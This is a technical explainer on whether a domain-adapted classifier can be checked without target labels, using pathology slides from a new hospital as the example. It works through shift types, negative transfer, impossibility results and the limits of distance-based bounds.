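# Checking whether an adapted model has transferred to a target domain without target labels

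## What does it mean for an adapted model to have transferred?

Unsupervised domain adaptation means adjusting a machine-learning model trained on labelled data from one setting to a new setting where only unlabelled data exist. In a standard example from pathology, experts at three hospitals have marked tumours in images of lymph-node tissue, and a classifier has been trained on those images. A fourth hospital wants to use the classifier, but its scanner and stains differ from those at the other three, so the classifier will probably do worse there. The fourth hospital has plenty of slides but no pathologists free to label them. It can adapt the classifier to these slides, but it cannot then measure whether the adaptation worked, because measuring accuracy requires true labels.

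*WILDS* (2020), a collection of real-world distribution shifts, turned this case into a public benchmark, Camelyon17-WILDS. Each input is a patch of 96 by 96 pixels, and the label records whether the central 32 by 32 pixels contain any tumour. According to *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), the training set has 302,436 patches from three hospitals, with another 33,560 held out from the same slides. The test set has 85,054 patches from a different hospital. The benchmark includes labels for the test hospital, so researchers can adapt a model without them and use them afterwards to evaluate the result.

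Larger pretrained models have not removed the problem. Pathology foundation models are large networks that many tissue-analysis tasks share. In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) examined ten of them and found that all ten strongly encoded which medical centre an image came from. In November 2026, *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* reported better cross-centre robustness for every model in the study. A hospital adopting one of these models still has to check how its own copy performs.

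### Source, target and the ways they differ

Each patch x has a label y. The source domain is the distribution of pairs (x, y) at the three hospitals that supplied labels, and the target domain is the distribution at the fourth. A classifier's source error is the probability that it mislabels a random source patch, and its target error is the probability that it mislabels a random target patch. Accuracy is one minus error. The source-only model is the classifier before any adaptation.

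The joint distribution factors in two ways, p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x) = p(y) p(x | y), and the usual names for shifts depend on which factor stays fixed.

- Under covariate shift, p(x) changes and p(y | x) does not. The fourth hospital might see a different mix of tissue, while any given image means what it meant before.
- Under label shift, p(y) changes and p(x | y) does not. Tumour might appear in 10% of patches instead of 50%, with tumour looking the same as ever.
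- The labelling rule itself, p(y | x), can also change. Suppose pathologists at the fourth hospital count small clusters of cells as tumour and the others ignore them. Identical patches then carry different labels, and the unlabelled images can look exactly as they would have without the change.

Real shifts rarely fit these categories. The Camelyon17 benchmark sets are class-balanced by construction, which rules out label shift, but no working hospital can count on balanced classes. A new stain is also hard to classify, because it may produce images unlike anything in the source data. Weill and Wang (2026), in *Pseudo-Labeling for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Kernel GLMs*, prove guarantees under covariate shift but say their own Camelyon17 experiment falls outside that theory. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a research agenda on accidents in machine learning, called the covariate-shift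 assumption very strong and untestable, and warned that relying on it could lead to silent failures.

### How a model adapts without labels

Several adaptation methods and many of the checks use the model's predicted probabilities. A classifier's last layer gives each class k a raw score z_k, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j). Softmax confidence is the largest of these probabilities. Entropy, H(p) = −Σ_k p_k log p_k, measures how uncertain the prediction is. With natural logarithms, a 50/50 split between tumour and normal has entropy 0.69, a 90/10 split 0.33 and a 99/1 split 0.06.

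Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. A calibrated model correctly labels 90% of the patches on which it has 90% confidence. Deng, Suh and colleagues (2023) point out in *Confidence and Dispersity Speak* that a perfectly calibrated model's average confidence equals its accuracy, which makes confidence an appealing way to estimate accuracy without labels. They add that calibration methods seldom work well under distribution shift. Calibration can also fail while the model still distinguishes tumour from normal tissue as well as before. Bahumanya, Harshith and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Stability of Test-Time Adaptation in Computational Pathology*, ran 2,958 adaptations and found 54 in which discrimination barely changed but calibration clearly worsened. Two methods accounted for 51 of the 54, so the problem seems to lie more with particular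 methods than with adaptation in general.

The main families of adaptation method differ in what they change.

A network converts each patch into a list of internal numbers, its features, and alignment methods train it to produce similarly distributed features for source and target patches. Domain-adversarial training, of which DANN is the standard version, adds a second network that predicts from the features whether a patch is source or target. The first network is trained to make those predictions fail while still classifying the labelled source patches. CORAL is simpler and penalises differences between the means and covariances of the two sets of features. Pathologists' tools still use alignment. For example, *Discrepancy Minimization Improves Cross-Hospital Robustness in Digital Pathology* (2026) aligns features across hospitals while training on source labels. However, *AdaptMIL* (2026)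 reports that the standard combination of source training and alignment can fail in systems that classify a whole slide from its many patches.

Some methods train the model on pseudo-labels, which are its own predictions on the target patches, treated as if they were true. Pseudo-Label updates these predictions with every batch. FixMatch takes the prediction from a lightly altered copy of an image and trains the model to match it on a heavily altered copy. Noisy Student updates them less often, because it finishes training a teacher model before a student trains on the teacher's labels. In all three methods, a wrong pseudo-label trains the model to repeat the error.

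Tent adjusts a small set of a model's parameters to lower the entropy of its predictions on target data, which makes them more confident. A patch predicted at 90/10 between two classes moves towards 99/1, whether or not the favoured class is correct.

Many networks normalise each feature using the mean and variance it had during training. A darker stain in the target images shifts these statistics, so BN-Adapt re-estimates them on the target images and leaves the learned weights unchanged.

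Tent and BN-Adapt can run on a model already in use, which is called test-time adaptation. Errors can build up during this process until the model collapses. Self-supervised pre-training is a different approach. SwAV, for example, first learns to group unlabelled images, and the model is then trained on the source labels as usual.

Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021), in *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, tried six of these methods on Camelyon17, giving each one unlabelled patches from the target hospital. The methods' average accuracies, in per cent, were as follows.

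| Method | Source accuracy | Target accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (source-only) | 90.6 | 82.0 |
| CORAL | 90.4 | 77.9 |
| DANN | 86.9 | 68.4 |
| Pseudo-Label | 91.3 | 67.7 |
| FixMatch | 91.3 | 71.0 |
| Noisy Student | 93.2 | 86.7 |
| SwAV | 92.3 | 91.4 |

Four of the six left the classifier less accurate at the new hospital than it had been before, which is called negative transfer. Researchers first identified it in simple classifiers such as hierarchical naive Bayes and later found it in many other settings, according to *Attention Residual Fusion Network with Contrast for Source-free Domain Adaptation* (2025). The averages also hide how much results varied between runs. The standard deviation on the target was 7.4 points for the source-only recipe and 9.2 for DANN. A hospital gets only one run, so its result may be well above or below the average.

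Newer methods have not made negative transfer rare. *A Large Scale Benchmark for Test Time Adaptation Methods* (2025) found that, for outlining structures in tissue images, 6 of 20 methods improved the overlap with the reference outlines and 13 reduced it. When Gu, Liu and colleagues (2026) moved medical-image classifiers to new sites in *MedAdaptAgent*, re-estimating normalisation statistics did harm in 6 of 11 transfers and Tent did harm in 7.

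### Four questions that are easy to confuse

"Has the model transferred?" can mean at least four things:

1. What is the adapted model's target accuracy?
2. Is that accuracy above a required level?
3. Is the adapted model more accurate on the target than the source-only model?
4. Which of several adapted models is the most accurate on the target?

*Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles* (2021) defines accuracy estimation as using the labelled training data and the unlabelled test inputs to produce an estimate whose absolute difference from the true accuracy is small.

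Suppose the hospital requires 85% accuracy on target patches, the source-only classifier gets 62%, and the adapted one gets 70%. Adaptation helped, but the hospital still should not use the model. A second adapted model at 74% would be the best candidate and still fall eleven points short of the requirement. If the two adapted models instead scored 58% and 55%, a perfect selection rule would pick the 58% model, which is worse than the source-only classifier. A model can also meet the requirement despite negative transfer, for example if adaptation lowers accuracy from 91% to 87%.

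The precision of an estimate also matters. An estimate of 70%, accurate to within five points, is enough to reject a model that needs 85%, but it can't distinguish a 70% model from a 74% one. A score that overestimates every model's accuracy by exactly fifteen points ranks the candidates correctly, but it gives the 70% model a score of 85%, so the model appears to meet the requirement. Accurate estimates for every candidate and for the source-only model would answer all four questions, if their errors were smaller than the differences that matter. The accuracy question is therefore the most demanding of the four, and a hospital with a narrower question may not need to answer it.

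Gu and colleagues met the 62/70/85 situation in practice when they moved a prostate-cancer classifier from one medical centre to another. They measured AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance. The unadapted model scored 0.708 at its home centre and 0.479 at the new one. Tent raised the score at the new centre to 0.508, the best result of any adjustment they tried. Adaptation helped, but the classifier is still useless there because it performs barely better than chance.

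### Why held-out source accuracy does not settle the matter

The usual way to test a classifier is to score it on labelled examples held out from training. Held-out patches from the three source hospitals measure source error, and a larger set measures it more precisely, but this does not show how the classifier performs at the fourth hospital, the target. In Sagawa and colleagues' results, Pseudo-Label raised source accuracy by 0.7 points but lowered target accuracy by 14.3. Pseudo-Label and SwAV differ by one point in source accuracy and by almost 24 points in target accuracy.

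Performance on the source can even improve while performance on the target gets worse during a single training run. Weill and Wang trained an image classifier on hospitals 1 to 3 of Camelyon17, saved a copy after each of eight passes through the data, and tested the copies on hospital 5. They used no adaptation method, so the only choice was when to stop training. The loss on held-out source patches fell from 0.111 after the first pass to 0.040 after the eighth, so the usual rule of picking the copy with the lowest source loss selected the last one. Meanwhile, the target loss rose from 0.659 to 1.953. The last copy classified 53.1% of target patches correctly, barely better than guessing on a balanced set, compared with 73.2% for the first copy. In two repeat runs, selecting by source loss again gave a late copy when an earlier one was better on the target.

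### Learning from the unlabelled data instead

That leaves the target's unlabelled data. The idea of estimating error rates from such data predates deep learning's success. Donmez, Lebanon and Balasubramanian (2010), in *Unsupervised Supervised Learning I*, showed that this is sometimes possible when the class frequencies are known, and they named domain adaptation as one motivation. Their simplest case has two classes and a classifier equally likely to err on either. If 80% of patches are normal and the classifier calls 32% of all patches tumour, its accuracy is (0.80 − 0.32) / (2 × 0.80 − 1) = 80%. This estimate depends entirely on the assumed class frequencies and equal error rates. When the classes are in equal proportion, as in Camelyon17, the denominator is zero, because a classifier of any accuracy would call half the patches tumour. Balasubramanian, Donmez and Lebanon (2011), in *Unsupervised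 Supervised Learning II*, extended the approach to another class of loss functions and used it to evaluate classifiers in transfer learning.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* took up the idea as one response to distributional change, calling it "unsupervised risk estimation" and crediting the formalism to the 2010 paper. The task is to "estimate the labeled risk of the model" from unlabelled test data, where risk is the expected loss. *Concrete Problems* described this as attractive for safety because an estimator could succeed even where accurate prediction is hopeless, by reporting a large risk. Much of this early work needed known class frequencies or classifiers that err independently, and *Seed Word Selection for Weakly-Supervised Text Classification with Unsupervised Error Estimation* (2021) argued that real datasets and classifiers cannot meet most such assumptions. Some assumption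 is unavoidable because unlabelled data alone cannot, in general, determine target accuracy.

Donmez and colleagues treated the classifier as a finished black box, but an adapted classifier has already trained on the target data, often to improve the quantity that a label-free check would measure. After domain-adversarial training, one might test whether a fresh network can still distinguish source features from target features. If it cannot, the training has met its objective, but the classifier may still misclassify many tumours. After entropy minimisation, average confidence is high because the training raised it. A classifier that labels every patch normal with near-certainty has almost zero entropy but is right only half the time on a balanced set.

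More elaborate checks have the same problem. The score in *Can We Evaluate Domain Adaptation Models Without Target-Domain Labels?* (Yang, Qian and colleagues, 2023) includes the mutual information between inputs and predictions, which is high when predictions are individually confident and evenly spread over the classes. This term is low for a classifier that calls everything normal, but it would reach its maximum for one that confidently swapped tumour and normal on a balanced set. Deng and colleagues found that an even spread of predictions tracked accuracy closely, with rank correlations above 0.95 on corrupted versions of a standard image test set, but their classifiers had never adapted to those test sets. Several adaptation methods, as Yang and colleagues note, use mutual information as a training objective, which directly encourages an even spread.

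A check can still be useful when it measures the same quantity that adaptation optimised. If alignment has matched tumours with tumours, both similarity and accuracy will have risen. But the check may look equally good when accuracy has not improved. Gu and colleagues saw this with entropy. For each of ten image-segmentation models, they compared the original with several adapted versions, some of which Tent had trained to have low entropy, and chose the one with the lowest entropy. This rule replaced nine of the originals, and five of the replacements were worse.

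## Can target accuracy be worked out from unlabelled data at all?

Entropy often picked the worse segmentation model in that last experiment, and in general no other score can fix this. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved that the target accuracy of an arbitrary classifier is identifiable only if p_t(y | x), the probability of each label given each target input, is identifiable too. A quantity is identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions leave only one possible value for it. The proof assumes full knowledge of the source distribution p_s(x, y) and the distribution of target inputs p_t(x), which is more than any hospital has, so the limit doesn't come from sampling noise.

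The proof is short. If only one p_t(y | x) is possible, anyone can compute a classifier's error by averaging over the target inputs. Now suppose that two labelling rules, p and p′, both fit everything observed but differ on some target inputs. Take a classifier that predicts class 0 wherever p makes class 1 more likely than p′ does, and class 1 wherever p makes it less likely. Its error under p is larger than its error under p′ by

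∫ |p(y=1 | x) − p′(y=1 | x)| p_t(x) dx,

which is greater than zero. The observed data are the same in both cases, so any method that uses only those data gives the same estimate in both and must be wrong in at least one. Garg and colleagues conclude that identifying accuracy is as hard as identifying the best possible classifier. That makes sense, since anyone who could measure every classifier's accuracy without labels could simply keep the most accurate one.

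The word "arbitrary" matters because the 2010 formula for a classifier with known class frequencies and equal error rates recovers accuracy without fixing p_t(y | x). The formula relies on an assumption about the classifier instead of the shift.

### One set of data, several answers

Suppose a simple classifier reduces each patch to one binary feature x and calls the patch tumour (y = 1) whenever x = 1. Half of the source patches are tumour, and x = 1 in 90% of these and in 20% of the normal ones. The classifier therefore misses 10% of tumours and wrongly flags 20% of normal patches, which gives a source error of 15%. Overall, x = 1 in 55% of source patches and in 76% of patches at the new hospital.

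Under label shift, tumour and normal patches look the same as before and only their proportions change. If π is the share of tumour patches, then 0.9π + 0.2(1 − π) = 0.76, so π is 0.8. The target error is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 20% = 12.0%.

Under covariate shift, the proportion of tumour patches at each value of x is the same in the source and the target. In the source, 18.2% of patches with x = 1 are normal and 11.1% of patches with x = 0 are tumour, and the classifier gets these wrong. In the target, 76% of patches have x = 1 and 24% have x = 0, so the error is 0.76 × 18.2% + 0.24 × 11.1% = 16.5%.

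If we assume nothing, the labels at the new hospital could match x every time or never. All four cases below are consistent with everything the hospital can observe.

| Assumption about the target | Tumour share when x = 1 | Tumour share when x = 0 | Tumour share overall | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label shift | 94.7% | 33.3% | 80.0% | 12.0% |
| Covariate shift | 81.8% | 11.1% | 64.8% | 16.5% |
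| Label always equals x | 100% | 0% | 76.0% | 0% |
| Label never equals x | 0% | 100% | 24.0% | 100% |

If the hospital requires 85% accuracy, the classifier passes under label shift and fails under covariate shift. More unlabelled patches would make the estimate of 76% more precise, to within about 2.6 points with a thousand patches and about 0.1 with a million, but they would not narrow the gap between the 12.0% and 16.5% error rates.

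Garg and colleagues conclude, as a corollary, that without assumptions about the classifier, no single method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift. A method that is right under label shift gives 12.0% here, so it is wrong if the shift was covariate shift. Their own example uses two bell curves in place of a binary feature, and their claim that the two assumptions give different errors for every classifier is slightly too strong. As the decision threshold moves from "always class 1" to "always class 0", the covariate-shift error starts as the larger of the two and ends as the smaller, so at some threshold the two errors are equal. The corollary still holds, because it needs only one classifier for which the errors differ.

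### Which assumptions the data can test

Unlabelled data cannot refute covariate shift, the assumption that a given input has the same label probabilities in the source and the target. Whatever target inputs we observe, if they also occur in the source, they could have the same label probabilities there. Unlabelled data can only check the usual side condition that the source covers all the inputs found in the target. Checking whether the label probabilities are the same requires target labels.

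Label shift is easier to refute with unlabelled data. If it holds, the target input distribution must be a mixture of the source class distributions, so in the example x = 1 must occur in between 20% and 90% of target patches. If it occurred in 95% of them, the tumour share would have to be 107%, and the hospital could reject label shift. Richer inputs make this test harder to pass. For example, if a new stain produces images unlike any in the source, label shift cannot hold for the raw pixels.

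Passing the test confirms very little, though. The 76% passes, and it would be exactly the same figure if covariate shift were the truth. The class distributions must also be linearly independent, which for two classes just means that they differ. If x were equally common in tumour and normal patches, every tumour share would fit. (Estimating that share with real classifiers is a subject of its own, taken up with reweighting.)

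Garg and colleagues also describe weaker versions of both assumptions, which apply to features h(x) that keep all the information relevant to the label. The weaker label shift assumption would hold despite the new stain if some set of features ignored the stain and lost nothing else. But whether the features keep everything relevant in the target again depends on the target labels.

Knowledge from outside the data can rule out assumptions that the data alone cannot. Suppose the hospital knows from its records that 80% of its patches are tumour. Covariate shift implies 64.8%, so it must be false. Label shift is consistent with the evidence but not proven by it, and without assuming it, the error could be anything from 4% to 44%. That range is much narrower than 0 to 100%, but still too wide to decide whether to use the classifier.

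### What the impossibility theorems rule out

An older set of results concerns learning a good target classifier, as opposed to measuring one. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, considered three assumptions that researchers had used to justify adaptation:

- Covariate shift holds.
- The source and target inputs are similarly distributed, as judged by a distance that depends on the set of classifiers the learner may choose from.
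- Some classifier in that set has low error on both domains. The measure is the joint error, λ = min_h [source error of h + target error of h].

They proved that covariate shift combined with either similar inputs or a low joint error is not enough. In each case, for every learning method and sample size, some labelling of the target gives the method an error of at least 50% with probability at least one half.

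The construction for similar inputs places points along a line and assigns them alternately to the source and the target. The points are so close together that the distance between the two domains is tiny. All the source points have label 0, and the target points are either all 0 or all 1. No point belongs to both domains, so covariate shift holds either way. A learner receives the same data in both cases, and the target errors of any classifier it produces add up to 100% across the two. Accuracy can't be reliably estimated from this data either, because a classifier that always predicts 0 has a target error of 0% in one case and 100% in the other. Any estimate is therefore off by at least 50 percentage points in one of the cases.

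The example for low joint error uses classifiers that cut a line at one point, labelling everything to the left as 1 and everything to the right as 0. The source labels are 1 along most of the line, then 0 for a short stretch, then 1 again for an even shorter stretch at the end. The target lies entirely within that last stretch. A cut at the far right does well on both domains if the target labels are 1, and a cut where the zeros begin does well on both if they are 0. A good joint classifier therefore exists in either case, but the data are not enough to tell which one it is.

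In nearly the same set-up, the data can also fail to show whether adaptation has helped. A learner trained on the source alone places its cut where the zeros begin. If the source examples are reweighted to resemble the target, it places the cut at the far right. This adaptation lowers the target error from 100% to almost 0% if the target labels are 1, but raises it from 0% to almost 100% if they are 0. *When Is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable from Unlabeled Evidence?* (Jhawar and Wang, 2026) gives a less extreme pair of targets, whose inputs are identical, so even unlimited unlabelled data would not distinguish them. Adapting lowers the error from 56% to 25% in one and raises it from 21% to 53% in the other.

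Similar source and target inputs and a low joint error are together sufficient for adaptation, so covariate shift need not also be assumed. Unlabelled data can measure the distance between the inputs, but checking the joint error takes target labels because it includes the error on the target domain.

Covariate shift fixed the answer at 16.5% in the one-feature example because both values of x appeared in the source thousands of times. It contributes much less with images, where hardly any target patch is identical to a source patch. Ben-David and colleagues point out that almost any labels are then consistent with covariate shift. The assumption narrows the answer only when combined with another, for instance that similar-looking patches have similar labels. Even under strong assumptions, the number of examples needed can grow without limit as the set of possible inputs grows, as Ben-David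 and Urner showed in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*. They also found that in some settings most of those examples can be unlabelled target ones, so unlabelled data can help find the answer once the assumptions make that possible.

### Conditions that make the answer recoverable

Later researchers have looked for assumptions that do determine the target labels. Gulrajani and Hashimoto (2022), in *Identifiability Conditions for Domain Adaptation*, assume that a one-to-one map turns each target input into a source input with the same label probabilities. An example would be a transformation that recolours every slide from the new hospital to match the old hospitals' stains. Given the right map, the source classifier can be applied to the mapped inputs, and its target error will equal its source error.

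Several maps may fit. If the inputs in both domains are spread evenly around a circle, every rotation turns one set into the other, but different rotations give different labels. Gulrajani and Hashimoto prove that any two linear maps that fit must differ by a symmetry of the source inputs, which is a linear transformation that leaves their distribution unchanged. If the only symmetry is the identity, which leaves every input where it is, only one linear map fits. They show that suitable conditions on the inputs' third moments, which measure lopsidedness, rule out all other symmetries.

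They also devised a test for this, CERTIFY, which splits a dataset, applies a random rotation to one part, and checks whether a mapping algorithm recovers the rotation. A symmetry in the data would sometimes lead the algorithm to a different answer. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, they reduced each image to 32 numbers and bounded how far apart two maps that fit the data could send the same point. With 70,000 images the bound was 0.56, slightly more than the typical distance of 0.51 between a digit and its nearest neighbour with a different label. With a million images, most of them generated by distorting the originals, the bound fell to 0.16, so maps that fit the data should mostly agree about the labels.

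CERTIFY is real progress on the testing problem because it needs no target labels. It tests whether the map is unique, but it assumes that a label-preserving map exists, and it covers only linear maps. No such map exists in the one-feature example, because leaving x alone gives 76% ones and swapping its values gives 24%, while the source has 55%. If both domains had been at exactly 50%, both maps would have fitted and given opposite labels.

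Kong, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Partial Identifiability for Domain Adaptation*, use several labelled source domains instead of one. They assume that hidden factors generate each image. Some factors (the content) have the same distribution in every domain, while a few others (the style) vary between domains. Each domain can stretch or squeeze the values of a style factor but cannot reorder them. Class frequencies are also assumed to be the same in every domain. Under these assumptions and some technical conditions, the labelled sources and the unlabelled target inputs determine the target's joint distribution of inputs and labels, and therefore the accuracy of any classifier on the target.

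With n changing factors, the proof requires 2n + 1 domains that differ enough from one another. Three labelled hospitals and a fourth unlabelled one make four domains, which is enough for one changing factor. If stain and scanner each contributed just one factor, the proof would require five domains. The fourth hospital would also need the same tumour frequency as the others, which is unlikely. Li, Cai and colleagues, in *Subspace Identification for Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*, call requirements of this kind stringent and try to relax them. *A General Representation-Based Approach to Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (2026) extends the approach to a more general setting, but still has to assume that the changes between domains are confined to a few dimensions.

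### Are real shifts worst cases?

People who design practical methods can fairly reply that the constructions above are contrived, and that nobody expects a hospital to label tumours by the opposite rule. Ben-David and colleagues themselves say that adaptation clearly works in practice. After their impossibility result, Garg and colleagues proposed a confidence-threshold method that predicted target accuracy two to four times more accurately than earlier methods on a range of benchmarks, though they say it must fail on some shifts.

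Dong, Liu and Mao (2025) formalise the reply in *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*. They object that worst-case analysis gives too much weight to "hard but rare" problems, so they average over a known probability distribution of problems (the prior) instead. Each problem consists of a source, a target and a labelling rule that both share, so the analysis assumes covariate shift. The data and the prior determine how probable each labelling rule is, and the best learner gives each target input its most probable label. The remaining uncertainty about the target labels sets a lower bound on any learner's error.

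In one of their examples, the inputs lie on a circle, and a straight line through the centre, at a random angle, divides the two classes. The source covers a quarter of the circle. If the target is the opposite quarter, the best learner makes no errors, because opposite points always have opposite labels. If the target is an adjacent quarter, the best learner's error averages 12.5% even with infinite data. The error is zero when the line crosses the source quarter, because the source labels show where the line is. It averages 25% when the line crosses the target quarter, because the source labels don't show where it crosses. The more distant target is therefore the easier one, so the similarity between domains can be a misleading guide to transfer.

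The actual error can also be far from the average. When the line passes through the target quarter, the best learner guesses that the line runs through the middle of the quarter, and its actual error can be anything from 0% to 50%. A hospital in that position could correctly report an expected error of 25% without knowing whether its actual error was close to 0% or to 50%.

The reply therefore depends on hard shifts being rare and on the next shift coming from the same population as the ones on which researchers tested the method. Dong and colleagues assume a prior that makes this true. In practice, the evidence is a record of success on benchmarks, where labels were available for checking. That is decent evidence for a new shift that resembles the benchmarks, but deciding whether it does takes judgement. Garg and colleagues' own method still had large errors when the target contained new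 subtypes of the source classes, which is not an unusual situation.

The claim is even harder to support for adapted models. Garg and colleagues kept the classifier fixed without adapting it, so their benchmark results cover only unadapted models. Bad outcomes are not rare for adapted models, as the negative transfer on Camelyon17 showed.

A weaker assumption is that the label probabilities have changed, but not by much. If neither of the two probabilities in the one-feature example has moved by more than ten percentage points from its source value, the target error lies between 6.5% and 26.5%. This range excludes the absurd cases, but the hospital needs an error below 15%, and the classifier could still fall on either side of that limit. To be sure that the classifier fails, the hospital would have to know that the probabilities had moved by less than about 1.5 points.

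## Does it help to check that the two domains look alike to the model?

Unlabelled data can at least show how similar the two domains are. A hospital that has adapted its classifier could pass old and new slides through the network and compare the resulting features. If the features look alike, the hospital might hope that the classifier works equally well on both sets of slides.

### Three ways to measure the gap

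One way to check this is to train a new network, called a domain classifier, to tell source features from target features. Its error e on held-out examples, half from each domain, gives the proxy A-distance, 2(1 − 2e). If the classifier can only guess, e is 50% and the distance is 0. An error of 5% gives a distance of 1.8, and an error of 0% gives the maximum of 2. With 1,000 held-out examples and e near 50%, the distance has a standard error of about 0.06.

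The measured distance between the domains depends on what the domain classifier can learn. In the extreme case, described by Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, the only classifiers allowed always return the same answer, so every pair of domains is at distance zero. A network that is too small or badly trained can also miss a real difference.

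Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) needs no second network. It is the largest difference between the source average and the target average that any function from a chosen family can show. In practice it comes from a kernel k(a, b), which scores how similar two examples are:

MMD² = mean k(s, s′) + mean k(t, t′) − 2 × mean k(s, t),

where s and s′ are source examples and t and t′ are target examples. The result is zero when examples are as similar across the domains as within them.

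The Fréchet distance compares only means and covariances:

‖μ_s − μ_t‖² + Tr(Σ_s + Σ_t − 2(Σ_s Σ_t)^½).

Here μ is the average feature vector, Σ the covariance matrix, and Tr the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For a single feature, the distance is the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. A feature with one peak in the source and two in the target can therefore have a distance of zero.

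### The part of the bound that needs target labels

The usual justification for these measures is the Ben-David bound. For any classifier h in a chosen set,

target error of h ≤ source error of h + ½d + λ.

The divergence d is twice the largest difference between how often two classifiers in the set disagree on source inputs and how often they disagree on target inputs. λ is the joint error from the impossibility theorems.

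The proof takes three steps. Let h* be the classifier with the lowest total of source and target error.

1. On the target, h errs at most as often as h* errs plus as often as the two disagree.
2. They disagree on the target at most ½d more often than on the source.
3. On the source, they disagree at most as often as the sum of their two errors.

Adding these up gives the bound. We can connect it to the proxy A-distance by turning any two classifiers into a domain classifier that guesses "target" either wherever they disagree or wherever they agree. If e is the error of the best domain classifier of this kind, ½d equals 1 − 2e. When e is 45% and the source error is 5%, the target error is at most 15% plus λ. When e is 5%, the limit is 95% plus λ, which is too loose to be useful, and bounds of this kind are often that loose in practice.

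The hospital can estimate the source error and the divergence, but it can't estimate λ without target labels. *DIRL* (2020), a method for transferring robot skills from simulation to reality, notes that researchers widely assume λ is small.

That assumption is riskier after adaptation, because λ depends on the features. Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019) proved in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* that restricting classifiers to a learned set of features can lower the divergence but never raise it, and can raise λ but never lower it. Bouvier, Very and colleagues (2020) conclude in *Robust Domain Adaptation* that the gain from alignment has to exceed the increase in λ, which nobody can guarantee in practice. Alignment training therefore reduces the source error and the divergence, which the hospital can check, but may increase λ, which it can't check.

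### Perfect alignment with every label wrong

Zhao and colleagues constructed a worst case for this. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, with label 0 up to −½ and label 1 above it. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, with label 1 below 1½ and label 0 from there on. The two domains don't overlap, so a domain classifier separates them perfectly. Yet a label classifier that outputs 1 between −½ and 1½, and 0 elsewhere, makes no errors on either domain.

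If the network adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input, both sets of features are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and no distance measure can detect a difference. But a source input of −0.25, with label 1, and a target input of 1.75, with label 0, both move to 0.75. The labels conflict in this way at every point, so any prediction a classifier makes is right in one domain and wrong in the other. Its source and target error rates therefore always add up to 100%, and a classifier with no source errors gets every target example wrong.

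If the network instead maps each target input x to 2 − x, the features again match perfectly, and this time the labels match too. The table compares both maps with a source-only classifier that outputs 1 for everything above −½.

| Features | Proxy A-distance | Source error | Target error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted inputs | 2 | 0% | 50% |
| Target mapped to x − 1 | 0 | 0% | 100% |
| Target mapped to 2 − x | 0 | 0% | 0% |

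Either map makes the domains look identical and keeps the source error at zero. One removes all the target errors and the other doubles them, but the hospital would see the same numbers in both cases. *Understanding the Limits of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation via Data Poisoning* (2021) shows this more generally with a lower bound on target error that can be small or large even when the features match and the source error is minimal. It also describes attacks that use poisoned data to push adaptation towards high target error.

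An even simpler way to get a distance of zero is to give every input the same features. This is easy to catch, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge, because the source error also rises. With two equally common classes, it would be 50%. Anyone who reports a distance should therefore also report the source error.

Johansson and colleagues show how a network can keep its source error low and still discard information it needs on the target. Their argument can be illustrated with a square whose horizontal axis is stain colour and whose vertical axis is cell crowding, both running from −1 to 1. In both domains, a patch is tumour if its crowding is above zero. The source occupies the upper-left and lower-right quarters, and the target occupies the other two. A network that keeps only crowding makes no errors on either domain. A network that keeps only colour also makes no errors on the source, where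 every tumour patch is on the left, but it gets every target patch wrong because the tumour patches there are on the right. Each feature on its own has the same distribution in both domains, so the distance between the domains is zero whichever feature the network keeps.

Covariate shift holds for the original patches in this example, since colour and crowding together determine the label in the same way in both domains. It fails for colour alone, because once crowding is discarded, the same colour predicts the label differently in each domain. So an assumption that is reasonable for the images may be false for the features the hospital is comparing.

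Matching distributions can also be unnecessary. Under covariate shift, the source only needs to cover the target inputs, even if some are much rarer in one domain. Johansson and colleagues compare a problem with full coverage to one where part of the target lies outside the source. Only the first is solvable from the available data, but it has the larger MMD. Their alternative measure, which counts only target inputs that are scarce in the source, is 0 for the solvable problem and 0.33 for the other. Their new bound still includes an unobservable term for lost information.

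### When the classes have different frequencies

Suppose half of the source patches are tumour but 90% of the target patches are. If the features have the same distribution in both domains, the classifier must call the same share of patches, q, tumour in each. Any gap between q and the true tumour share comes from misclassified patches, so the error is at least |q − 0.5| on the source and |q − 0.9| on the target. Whatever q is, the two errors add up to at least 0.4. A classifier with no source errors would call half the target patches tumour and misclassify at least 40% of all target patches.

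Partial alignment relaxes the limit. If the best possible domain classifier is wrong 45% of the time, the share the model calls tumour can differ by up to ten percentage points between the domains, so the error rates in the two domains must still add up to at least 0.3.

Zhao and colleagues proved a general lower bound of this type:

source error + target error ≥ ½(d_Y − d_Z)²,

where d_Y is the distance between the two sets of class frequencies and d_Z the distance between the two sets of features. The bound applies when d_Y is at least as large as d_Z. Both are Jensen–Shannon distances, which run from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for ones that never overlap. For 50% against 90% with perfect alignment, it gives only about 0.07, much less than the direct argument. Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized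 Label Shift*, extended it to any number of classes and to CDAN, a variant of DANN whose second network also receives the classifier's predictions.

These bounds can reveal some bad cases, but they can't confirm that a case is good. In the example with the two maps, both domains have equal class frequencies, so the bound is zero even though the errors add up to 100%. Camelyon17 is also class-balanced, so unequal class frequencies can't explain why DANN lost almost 14 points of target accuracy there.

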